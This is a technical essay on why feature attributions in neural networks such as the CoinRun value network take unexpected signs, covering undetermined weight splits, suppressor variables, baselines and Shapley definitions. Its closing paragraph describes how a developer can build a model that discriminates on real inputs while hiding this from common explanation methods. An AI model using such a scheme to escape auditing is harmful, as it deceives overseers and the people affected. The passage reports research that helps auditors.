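This kind of error could easily arise in the CoinRun agent, which has no memory and sees only part of the level. An enemy just outside the frame can therefore affect the outcome. If such enemies were slightly more common when one buzzsaw unit responded more strongly than its neighbour, the weights of the two units could move far apart. The unexpected sign would then improve the network's predictions, as a suppressor's sign does, and retraining on more levels would not remove it.

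### The split that gradient descent reaches

The toy example assumes that a network could just as well end up with weights (3, −1) as with (1, 1). Both minimize the loss, but which minimum training reaches depends on the initial weights and the update rule.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. For two identical features with a target sum of 2, take the loss

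$$L = \tfrac12\,(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2.$$

Its derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_1 + w_2 - 2$, and its derivative with respect to $w_2$ is the same. At every step both weights therefore change by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. From a start at (0, 0), each weight increases by 1 and training ends at (1, 1). From (2, −2), where the difference is 4, each weight also increases by 1, and training ends at (3, −1). (Adam, a common variant that rescales the step of each weight using its past gradients, also preserves the difference, because identical gradients receive identical rescaling.)

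This is a case of a general result about linear regression with more than one perfect solution. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that every gradient is a combination of the data points, so gradient descent never moves in a direction orthogonal to all of them. It therefore finds the solution closest to its starting point. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) derives the same result for gradient flow, the limit of very small steps. From the origin, the distance to (1, 1) is $\sqrt2$ and the distance to (3, −1) is $\sqrt{10}$. From (2, −2), these distances are swapped.

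Researchers call this the minimum-norm bias, because starting at zero leads to the solution with the smallest weights. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) stresses that the bias comes from the starting point alone, with no explicit penalty on large weights. This dependence on the starting point is specific to problems like regression, where the weights stay finite. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) finds that when a linear network can separate two classes perfectly, its weights grow without limit and their final direction doesn't depend on where they began. Fitting a value function is a regression problem, so its final weights depend closely on where they started.

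The toy example is therefore missing a step. If training begins with small weights, gradient descent on two identical features leads to something close to (1, 1). For two weights with a final sum of $S$ and a starting difference of $D$, the end point is

$$w_1 = \frac{S + D}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{S - D}{2},$$

and the signs are opposite only if $|D|$ is greater than $|S|$.

How often the two weights end up with opposite signs depends on the size of the total effect. If both starting weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, opposite signs are practically impossible when the sum has to reach 2, but occur 48% of the time when it has to reach only 0.1. This favours the collinearity explanation for the buzzsaw, since an ordinary buzzsaw lowers the value only slightly, so the total to divide is small.

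Larger groups of correlated features are also more likely to include weights with the wrong sign. With $m$ identical features, gradient descent adds the same amount to every weight, so each one ends at $S/m$ plus the difference between its starting value and the group's average starting value. If the weights of 20 identical features sum to 2, the equal share is only 0.1. With the same random starting weights as before, each feature has a 15% chance of a negative weight, so on average 3 of the 20 have the wrong sign.

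### When the features are not quite identical

When the correlation is below 1, the data do affect the difference between the weights, but slowly. In the example with true weights (1, 1) and $\rho = 0.99$, ignoring noise, each step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 removes about 20% of the error in the sum but only 0.1% of the error in the difference. Starting from (2, −2), the weights after 50 steps are about (2.90, −0.90). The sum is essentially correct by then, and the loss has almost stopped falling, but the second weight becomes positive only after about 690 steps.

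Whether a starting difference survives thus depends on how long training continues and how close the correlation is to 1. Hilton and colleagues trained their agent for a long time, which would tend to erase differences between features that are similar but not identical.

Research on neural networks suggests that part of the random initialization survives training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that if the data never vary in some direction and training uses no regularization, the first-layer weights along that direction keep their random starting values. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that noise in the missing directions, together with enough data, can limit these weights, though the noise reduces accuracy.

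Those results require directions in which the data don't vary at all. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated how small changes to a network's starting weights would change its weights after training. In many directions in weight space, the changes passed through training almost unmodified. They had almost no effect on the network's output for data like the training data, but did affect it for data far from the training data.

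An undetermined split has the same pattern. The weight of a coin detector describes what happens when the coin detector's activation increases and the wall detector's does not, which almost never occurs in the training data. However, Belrose and Scherlis studied the weights of whole networks, not pairs of correlated detectors. Their result makes it plausible that differences survive, but does not show that they are large enough to reverse a sign.

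### Weight decay, lasso and boosted trees

Many training procedures add a penalty for large weights. Weight decay, called ridge regression in the linear case, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 2 for (1, 1) and 10 for (3, −1), so the penalty favors (1, 1). For identical features, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ multiplies the difference between the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step of size $\eta$, so the difference steadily shrinks whatever its starting value. With $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$, a starting difference of 4 falls below the sum of the weights after about 74 steps, and from then on the weights have the same sign. They end at about (0.95, 0.95) rather than (1, 1) because the penalty also shrinks the sum.

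The lasso instead penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 2 for (1, 1), (2, 0) and every other split of 2 into non-negative parts, so the lasso doesn't distinguish between these splits when the features are identical. The penalty rises to 4 for (3, −1), so neither penalty helps to explain opposite signs on identical features. If the CoinRun network had been trained with strong weight decay, a leftover difference in starting weights would be a poor explanation for the buzzsaw pair. An omitted influence would still be a possible explanation, because unequal weights would then fit the data better and the penalty would only moderate them.

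The split of credit also depends on the kind of model. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write that the lasso gives all the credit to one of the correlated features, random forests even out the credit as they grow, and the split in a neural network depends on its starting weights. Their claim about the lasso is too strong as a general rule. In the example with true weights (1, 1), any correlation below 1 and unlimited data, the lasso has a single best solution, which by symmetry gives both features the same weight.

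In boosted trees, the order of learning can decide how credit is split, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes how the first feature chosen from a correlated group keeps an advantage in later trees, although the predictions hardly depend on which feature was chosen first. In a test with five equally important features with correlations of 0.9, the credit concentrated more on one feature the more trees a single model had. Averaging over independently trained models with the same total number of trees removed this trend. Both preprints measure the size of a feature's importance, not its sign, so they show that the split can be arbitrary but not that a feature's credit can turn negative.

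### Scales and layers

Features in a network usually differ in scale, which makes the signs of some attributions easier to reverse. Suppose the second feature is always three times the first, $a_2 = 3a_1$, and the total effect at $a_1 = 1$ must be 2. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.6), which gives attributions of 0.2 and 1.8. The difference in scale makes the first feature's share so small that modest starting weights can make it negative, although the difference alone does not. Starting from (−0.3, 0.1), training ends at (−0.1, 0.7), which gives attributions of −0.1 and +2.1. If the features had equal scale, their starting weights would have to differ by more than 2 to make one share negative.

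Additional layers can enlarge an initial difference between the weights of two identical features. Suppose a detector in the next layer computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1a_1 + u_2a_2)$ from two identical features, and the value is $v\,h$. The gradients for $u_1$ and $u_2$ are identical, so $u_1 - u_2$ stays constant while training changes $v$. The effective weights of the two features are $v\,u_1$ and $v\,u_2$, so the difference between them grows with $v$.

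For example, start with $u_1 = 0.3$, $u_2 = -0.1$ and $v = 0.2$, and train with very small steps until the effective weights add up to 2. The weights change from (0.06, −0.02) to about (1.24, 0.76). The difference between them grows about sixfold, from 0.08 to 0.48, though both weights end up positive here. A network with many such detectors adds up many of these differences, some positive and some negative. Their sum is most likely to outweigh the common effect when that effect is small.

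The CoinRun network is more complicated than these examples. Layer 3a uses the same detectors at every position, so training can't adjust the weights of two neighbouring cells independently, and the buzzsaw detector also changes during training. If the sign pattern comes from an omitted influence on the outcome, it should mostly reappear in networks retrained from different starting weights. If it is left over from the initial random weights, it should vary from one network to the next.

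## Suppressors and signs that improve prediction

A sign left over from random starting weights does nothing for a network's predictions. But correlation can also produce an unexpected sign that the best possible model needs. Take a signal $z$, which is the target, and an independent disturbance $\eta$. A model has two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The second feature contains no information about $z$, so it cannot predict the target on its own. The first feature contains the signal, but the disturbance obscures it. A linear model with weights (1, −1) computes $(z + \eta) - \eta = z$ and makes no errors.

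Here $x_2$ is a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the target that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Its weight is negative only because the noise $\eta$ enters $x_1$ with a plus sign. If $x_1$ were $z - \eta$, the right weights would be (1, 1).

With a baseline of zero, the suppressor's attribution is $-\eta$. If $\eta = 0.5$, its attribution is −0.5 whether the target $z$ is 1 or −1. The other feature's attribution is +1.5 when $z = 1$ and −0.5 when $z = -1$.

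*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which a doctor uses a glucose reading to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In the paper's simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients. Suppose the reading is 140. For a patient who ate 100 grams, the expected readings are 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, and the probability of diabetes is about 2%. For a patient who ate 25 grams, the expected readings are 95 and 135, and the probability is over 99%.

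At a given reading, a larger breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes. Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, and found negative values for high carbohydrate intake. The negative sign is correct for inferring whether someone has diabetes, but it does not mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

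### The optimal weight of a suppressor

In practice a suppressor cancels only part of the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a model of this kind (XAI stands for explainable AI). The target $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2,$$

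where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best rule predicts the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ only makes the squared weights add up to 1. Since $x_2$ equals $\eta_2$, the best guess at $\eta_1$ from $x_2$ is $(c\,s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and the rule subtracts this guess from $x_1$.

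For $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the ratio $c\,s_1/s_2$ is about 1.01, so the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight of $x_1$, the only feature that contains the signal. The subtraction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises the rule's accuracy from about 87% with $x_1$ alone to about 97%.

A suppressor's weight can also be positive. In another case that Wilming and colleagues consider, $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, and the formula gives a weight of about 0.44 for the informative feature and about 0.90, roughly twice as much, for the suppressor.

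Wilming and colleagues don't expect suppressors in real data to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. This matters for CoinRun, because buzzsaws do affect the outcome. Suppose $x_2 = \varepsilon z + \eta_2$, so that the second feature contains a little of the signal. Its optimal weight is then proportional to

$$\varepsilon s_1^2 - c\,s_1s_2,$$

which in the example stays negative until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.63. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the feature has a correlation of about +0.39 with the target and an optimal weight of about −0.61. It is no longer a pure suppressor, but the cancellation still decides its sign.

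### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues worked out the results of more than ten explanation methods for this model. The table applies these results to the example with weights 0.70 and −0.71.

| Method | What it measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error with the weight at zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values between cases | 1.91 | 0.51 |
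| Activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | 0.91 | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among cases with a given value of the feature | Rises with $x_1$ | 0 |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of the M-plot's values | Above 0 | 0 |

(For the activation pattern of $x_1$, Wilming and colleagues' formula gives 0.20 instead of 0.91, because it leaves out the variance that comes from the signal itself.)

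Other methods that credit $x_2$ include LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input), partial dependence plots, and both common versions of SHAP (a method based on Shapley values). Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would alter a decision, also involve $x_2$. From the point (1, 0), the shortest path to the decision boundary lowers $x_1$ by 0.49 and raises $x_2$ by 0.50.

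Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $x_2$ a share of $-0.71\,x_2$, which has the opposite sign to $x_2$. The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for this method contains the square of $x_2$, which would make the share always negative. The square doesn't follow from the definition of integrated gradients, but they are right that the method gives the suppressor a nonzero share.

The activation pattern multiplies the covariance matrix of the features by the weights, which gives each feature's covariance with the model's output. The suppressor's covariance with $x_1$ is 0.506 and its variance is 0.5, so its covariance with the output is $0.703 \times 0.506 - 0.711 \times 0.5 = 0$. It is zero because, in any linear model fitted by least squares, each feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the target, which is zero for a suppressor.

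Shapley values can also divide $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains. Wilming and colleagues find that the suppressor's Shapley value is zero if one evaluates every subset of features with the same full model. If one trains a new model for each subset, as the method's inventors intended, the suppressor gets credit. In the example, $x_1$ alone explains about 56% of the variance and both features together explain 78%. Since $x_2$ alone explains nothing, its Shapley value is half of the increase from adding it to $x_1$, or about 11 percentage points.

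The problem also appears with more than two features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tests explanation methods on linear classifiers trained on synthetic images, where it is known exactly which pixels are related to the class. Most of the methods could not distinguish these pixels from suppressors.

### How a suppressor differs from an undetermined split

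A suppressor's weight belongs to a single best solution, whereas an undetermined split leaves many models with almost the same error. In the example with weights 0.70 and −0.71, the correlation between the two features is only about 0.53, because the signal adds variance to $x_1$ but not to $x_2$. This gives a variance inflation factor of only 1.4. In a least-squares fit to only 50 cases, the suppressor's weight would still be about 7 standard errors from zero.

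Weight decay doesn't remove the negative sign either. With a ridge penalty of $\lambda$, the two weights are proportional to $s_2^2 + \lambda$ and $-c\,s_1s_2$. A larger penalty shrinks the negative weight but never makes it positive, whereas with identical features it can. A strong enough lasso penalty would drop the suppressor, but the predictions would be less accurate.

Removing a feature can distinguish the two cases, but only after retraining. Suppose a model has two identical features with weights (3, −1). Deleting the second without retraining changes the output from 2 to 3, so the feature seems necessary. After retraining, the first feature gets a weight of 2 and the error returns to its original level. By contrast, deleting the suppressor lowers the accuracy from 97% to 87%, and retraining on $x_1$ alone cannot restore it.

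If a suppressor is a fixed input feature, its sign should also recur when one retrains the model from different starting weights. The sign of a detector inside a network may not recur, because the new network might learn a detector that responds to the signal without the disturbance, which leaves nothing to subtract. To test whether the positive buzzsaw unit acts as a suppressor, one could freeze the CoinRun network's layers up to 2b, retrain only the later layers several times, and check whether the positive sign recurs.

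### A hypothetical suppressor in CoinRun

A suppressor could arise in CoinRun if one detector responded to more than one kind of object. Suppose unit A is active for both buzzsaws and platforms, while unit B is active for platforms alone. Suppose also that a buzzsaw should lower the value by 0.03 and a platform should not affect it. The difference A − B isolates the buzzsaw, so the right value function is

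$$F = 0.90 - 0.03\,A + 0.03\,B.$$

| On screen | A | B | Share of A | Share of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1 | 1 | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 1 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Buzzsaw and platform | 2 | 1 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

A reader of the map would take platforms as a favorable sign, although they make no difference to the outcome in this example. Unit B has a positive share whenever it is active because it corrects for unit A's response to platforms.

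In the odd pair, however, a buzzsaw detector has the unexpected positive sign. Exchanging the roles produces that result. Let unit A respond to both objects as before, and let unit R respond only to buzzsaws. Suppose a platform lowers the value by 0.03 because it slows the agent down, and a buzzsaw lowers it by 0.005. The right weights are now −0.03 for A and +0.025 for R, so the buzzsaw detector has a positive share even though a buzzsaw lowers the value overall.

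With fixed weights, every unit of the buzzsaw channel would be positive, but a ReLU can again produce both signs. Let a detector in the next layer compute ReLU(A − R) at each position, and let

$$F = 0.90 - 0.03\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(A_j - R_j) - 0.005\sum_j R_j.$$

Where A is 2 and R is 1, the detector is active and a stronger R weakens it, so R's share is $0.03 - 0.005 = +0.025$. At a neighbouring position where A is 0.5 and R is 1, the ReLU blocks the detector, so only the last term remains and R's share is −0.005. The buzzsaw channel would then show a plus next to a minus, and both signs would help the prediction.

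Hilton comments that the network often uses its "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature for platforms alone. This makes it plausible that later layers subtract another detector from that feature, but doesn't prove it. Proving it would require looking at the weights of layer 3a and recording how the features vary together.

### Signs in a language model that resemble suppression

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, report a "suppressor-effect pattern" in a language model, but they use the term in a different sense. They fitted a ridge regression on 75 internal features of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to predict how likely the model is to begin a reply with "I can't". Features that detect harmful requests mostly had negative weights, as if harmful content made a refusal less likely.

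Habibi and colleagues explain the sign of several of these features by noting that the model often complies with such requests. One of the features detects requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that most activated this feature, compared with 42.9% of prompts overall. The feature's negative weight matches its relation to the target, so it is not a suppressor.

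The regression also has no intercept (a constant term). Because its features are never negative and its predictions are log-probabilities of around −28, many weights must be negative just to reach the right average, which alone is a reason for caution about their signs.

A feature for general informational requests comes closer to being a suppressor. It had the largest positive weight in five of the six experiments, although its correlation with refusal was −0.209. Habibi and colleagues call this an artifact of regularization, in which the feature partly offsets the large negative weights of the others. If this offsetting improved prediction, the feature would fit the description of a suppressor, but they do not report the accuracy without it.

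### Is crediting a suppressor an error?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that explanations should not credit suppressors. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that a feature receive a nonzero attribution only if it is statistically related to the target. Their argument is based on how people use attributions. A doctor who sees that a diagnosis depends on an irrelevant feature may reject a model that works well, and a scientist may mistake a suppressor for a cause of a disease.

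In one of their examples, a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using a relation between sex and job performance in the data, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature so that its predictions do not depend on sex. An auditor who sees only a large attribution can't tell these cases apart, although they call for opposite responses.

One reply is that the model uses the suppressor, so a faithful account of the model must credit it. Deleting $x_2$ lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and an explanation that gave it zero attribution would hide half of the calculation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend the general principle behind this reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, though they don't discuss suppressors. They argue that the right attribution depends on the application, and that most explanations should be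 true to the model because the model is what people want to explain. For debugging, Sarpong and Commey likewise favour asking how the prediction would change if one forced a single feature to its baseline value.

Haufe and colleagues answer that it is unclear what "using a feature" means. In their simplest example, $x_1 = y - x_2$, and the best model adds the two features to recover $y$. If someone edits only the input $x_2$, the output changes. But if the quantity that $x_2$ measures changes, $x_1$ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. For the same reason, they are not persuaded by tests that delete features and record the loss of accuracy. Methods that credit suppressors also score well on such tests.

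Their requirement can rule out features that matter only in combination. Let $y$ be the product of two independent coin flips, each coded as +1 or −1. The flips together determine $y$, but neither alone is related to it, so the statistical association property would rule out crediting either one. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that looking at one feature at a time misses information that features create together. Their alternative assesses a feature while treating the others as if someone had set them by intervention. It gives the breakfast an importance of zero, but it requires knowing what causes what in the data.

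The activation pattern avoids crediting suppressors, but it depends only on the model's outputs over the data, so two models with the same outputs have the same pattern. When the coin and the long wall always appear together, for example, weights of (1, 1) and (3, −1) would give identical patterns. This may suit a person who wants to know what a coin detector indicates about the game, but it would hide the difference in weights from a person who wants to know how the network arrives at its value.

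Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which question the attribution should answer. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want a list of the features a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. The CoinRun maps show how hidden units contribute to the network's value estimate, so a positive attribution to a buzzsaw unit would be correct if the unit cancels part of another detector's response. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the presence of a buzzsaw raises the network's value estimate.

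Training a model to ignore such a feature would also be a mistake. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a model that uses a watermark purely for suppression need not lose accuracy on images without the watermark. In the simplest example, if the disturbance is absent, then $x_1 = z$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the weights (1, −1) still give $z$. Accuracy falls only if the disturbance stays in $x_1$ while $x_2$ is missing.

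### Removing suppressors from explanations of nonlinear models

The activation pattern applies to linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended it with a method called PatternLocal. They illustrate the problem with three features,

$$x_1 = u + d, \qquad x_2 = v - d, \qquad x_3 = d,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $d$ are independent. The target is the sign of the product $uv$, so the best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The derivative of this product with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is

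$$x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3 = u - v.$$

The suppressor's gradient is +1 when $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, and −1 when $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, even though the suppressor cancels the same disturbance in both cases.

PatternLocal starts from a linear approximation of the model around one input, such as the one LIME produces. It then takes training examples near that input and calculates how each feature varies with the output of the approximation. In the toy problem, the weights of the approximation are proportional to $v$, $u$ and $u - v$. The covariance of $x_3$ with the approximation's output is therefore proportional to

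$$v - u + (u - v) = 0.$$

This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood that extends equally in every direction, the features would be almost uncorrelated, and the method would return nearly the original weights. The choice of neighbourhood therefore determines how much of the suppressor's attribution disappears.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64 by 64 pixel images of Tetris-like shapes against background noise. When the noise is spatially smooth, background pixels can act as suppressors for the shape's pixels. PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods and gave less false credit to the background on the nonlinear tasks. However, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods on images in which the correct pixels were known by construction, and no such ground truth exists for the hidden units of the CoinRun network.

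## How the sign depends on the comparison a method makes

Undetermined splits and suppressors explain how a model can end up with a weight of unexpected sign. The sign of an attribution can also change while the model and the input stay the same, because every attribution compares the output with some alternative, and different methods use different alternatives.

### The baseline

In a linear model, integrated gradients gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline. A feature with weight −1 and value 0.5 therefore gets $-1 \times (0.5 - 0) = -0.5$ against a baseline of 0 and $-1 \times (0.5 - 1) = +0.5$ against a baseline of 1. Both attributions are correct, because a value of 0.5 lowers the output compared with a value of 0 and raises it compared with a value of 1.

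In a linear model, two baselines give a feature attributions of opposite sign whenever the feature's value lies between them. Suppose one baseline is zero and the other is the feature's average over the data. If the feature is never negative, the two attributions differ in sign whenever its value is above zero but below average. This happens in half of all cases if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and more often if most values are small and a few are large. In an exponential distribution, for example, 63% of the values lie below the mean.

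Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, treated the choice of baseline for image classifiers as a question of what it means for a feature to be missing. Sarpong and Commey report that the study showed integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline can differ in sign for most features of the same input. They give no count or example, so "most" is a second-hand claim. The exponential example makes the claim plausible, at least for models that are close to linear.

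In a nonlinear model, changing the baseline of one feature also affects the shares of the others. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature one half. Sarpong and Commey note that a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, since only the second differs from its baseline. With a baseline of (2, 0), the shares are −0.5 and +1.5. The model outputs zero at all three baselines, so the shares sum to 1 each time, but the first feature's share goes from positive to zero to negative.

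No baseline is neutral. In an image, zero usually means black, so a black pixel gets no attribution against a zero baseline even if the model relies on it being black. Sarpong and Commey think zero is almost always the wrong baseline for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They find dependence on the baseline acceptable as long as researchers report their baseline and don't present the result as the only possible one.

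For the hidden layer of the CoinRun network, zero has a clearer meaning, which is that no detector responds. An average baseline would make the maps harder to read. Suppose two neighbouring buzzsaw units each have a weight of −0.03 and an average activation of 1, and their activations in one image are 0.5 and 2. Against the average, their shares are +0.015 and −0.03, so a map would show a plus beside a minus even though both units have the same weight. Against zero, the baseline Hilton and colleagues used, both shares are negative, at −0.015 and −0.06.

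However, a path from a zero baseline probably starts far from anything the network saw in training, because an image that activates no detector anywhere would be very unusual. Sarpong and Commey note that the training data doesn't constrain gradients there. The sign of a unit's attribution could therefore come from the early part of the path, where all activations are a small fraction of their real values, rather than from how the network behaves on actual images.

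### Shapley values

Integrated gradients moves all features together from the baseline to their input values, while Shapley values add features one at a time and average each feature's effect over every possible order.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. No party can win alone, but any two can. If the parties join one after another, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, although C has far fewer seats.

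For a model with a set $N$ of $n$ features, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

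Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which corresponds to the completeness of integrated gradients. Two features that contribute equally to every subset must get equal shares. A feature that never changes the output must get zero. If a game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

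These conditions don't specify how to compute $v(S)$. A network needs a number for every input, so a researcher has to choose what to substitute for the absent features.

### Filling in the absent features

Interventional attribution draws the absent features from the data without regard to the features still present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here $x_S$ are the actual values of the present features and $X_{\bar S}$ are random values of the absent ones. (Some papers call this the marginal version.) Conditional attribution draws the absent features only from cases that match the present ones:

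$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

When the features are independent, the two definitions agree. To see what correlation does, take

$$f = 3x_1 - x_2$$

at the point (1, 1). Let both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let them be normally distributed, so that the expected value of either feature, given that the other is 1, is $\rho$.

| Present features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ | Conditional $v$ at $\rho = 0.9$ |
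|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 3 | $3 - \rho$ | 2.1 |
| $x_2$ only | −1 | $3\rho - 1$ | 1.7 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With two features there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of its contribution when it comes first and its contribution when it comes second. The interventional value is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(-1 - 0) + (2 - 3)\big] = -1,$$

and the conditional value is

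$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(3\rho - 1) + (2 - 3 + \rho)\big] = 2\rho - 1.$$

The corresponding values for $x_1$ are 3 and $3 - 2\rho$, so the two features' values add up to 2 under both definitions. At $\rho = 0.9$ the conditional value of $x_2$ is +0.8. It changes sign at $\rho = 0.5$, although the model and the input stay the same.

The positive sign comes from the order in which $x_2$ is revealed first. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ makes it likely that $x_1$ is also high, so the expected output rises from 0 to 1.7. This increase consists of −1 from $x_2$ itself and +2.7 from the higher expected value of $x_1$. If $x_1$ is already known, learning $x_2$ lowers the output by 0.1. The average of +1.7 and −0.1 is +0.8.

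The conditional value can differ in sign from the correlation between the feature and the output. The covariance of $x_2$ with the output is $3\rho - 1$, which is positive when $\rho > 1/3$. At $\rho = 0.4$, $x_2$ is positively correlated with the output, but its conditional value is −0.2.

For any two weights and any input, the conditional values in this setting are

$$\phi_1 = w_1x_1 - T, \qquad \phi_2 = w_2x_2 + T, \qquad T = \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(w_1x_2 - w_2x_1).$$

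Correlation therefore moves an amount $T$ of credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. At (1, 1), this amount is proportional to the difference between the weights, so the transfer tends to even out the two features' shares.

The weights 3 and −1 come from the coin-and-wall example. With weights of 1 and 1 instead, each feature has a share of 1 at this input under both definitions. The conditional shares of the (3, −1) model also approach 1 and 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1. Conditional attribution, like the activation pattern, would therefore hide an undetermined split between the weights that interventional attribution would reveal.

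Integrated gradients is closer to the interventional definition because it uses only the model, the input and the baseline, not the correlations in the data. In a linear model with the mean as the baseline, it gives exactly the interventional values, here 3 and −1. So in the CoinRun maps, correlation cannot transfer credit between units in the way that produces $2\rho - 1$, and can affect a sign only through the weights the network learned.

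### Interventional or conditional?

The main argument for interventional values is that, unlike conditional values, they give zero to any feature the model doesn't use. If $f = x_1$, the formula above gives $x_2$ a conditional value of $\rho x_2/2$. At (1, 1) with $\rho = 0.9$, this is 0.45 of a total of 1. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that using conditional values confuses association with causation, and they recommend interventional values for almost every purpose. For example, someone checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode would not want a nonzero attribution just because postcodes correlate with income.

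Beechey and colleagues, who mainly use conditional values, reply that a guarantee about unused features matters less in machine learning, since many models use every feature. They interpret the share of $x_2$ as a measure of the information $x_2$ provides, whether or not the feature appears in the model's formula.

The case against interventional values is that they test the model on unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey write that Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management, argued that this can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. In the worked example, computing $v$ for $x_2$ alone means holding $x_2$ at 1 and drawing $x_1$ from its whole distribution. About 16% of these draws are below −1, but at $\rho = 0.9$, the chance that $x_1$ is below −1 when $x_2$ is 1 is less than 1 in 100,000.

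This does little harm in a linear model, where each input has the same effect everywhere. But suppose a second model is identical except that it adds 20 to the output whenever $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by more than 2. At $\rho = 0.9$ this happens about four times in a million, so the two models would be nearly impossible to distinguish by their predictions on real data. The interventional value of $x_2$ still changes from −1 to about +0.57, while its conditional value stays at about +0.8.

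A dishonest developer could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that common explanation methods generate. An explanation built from the artificial cases then does not reveal the discrimination.

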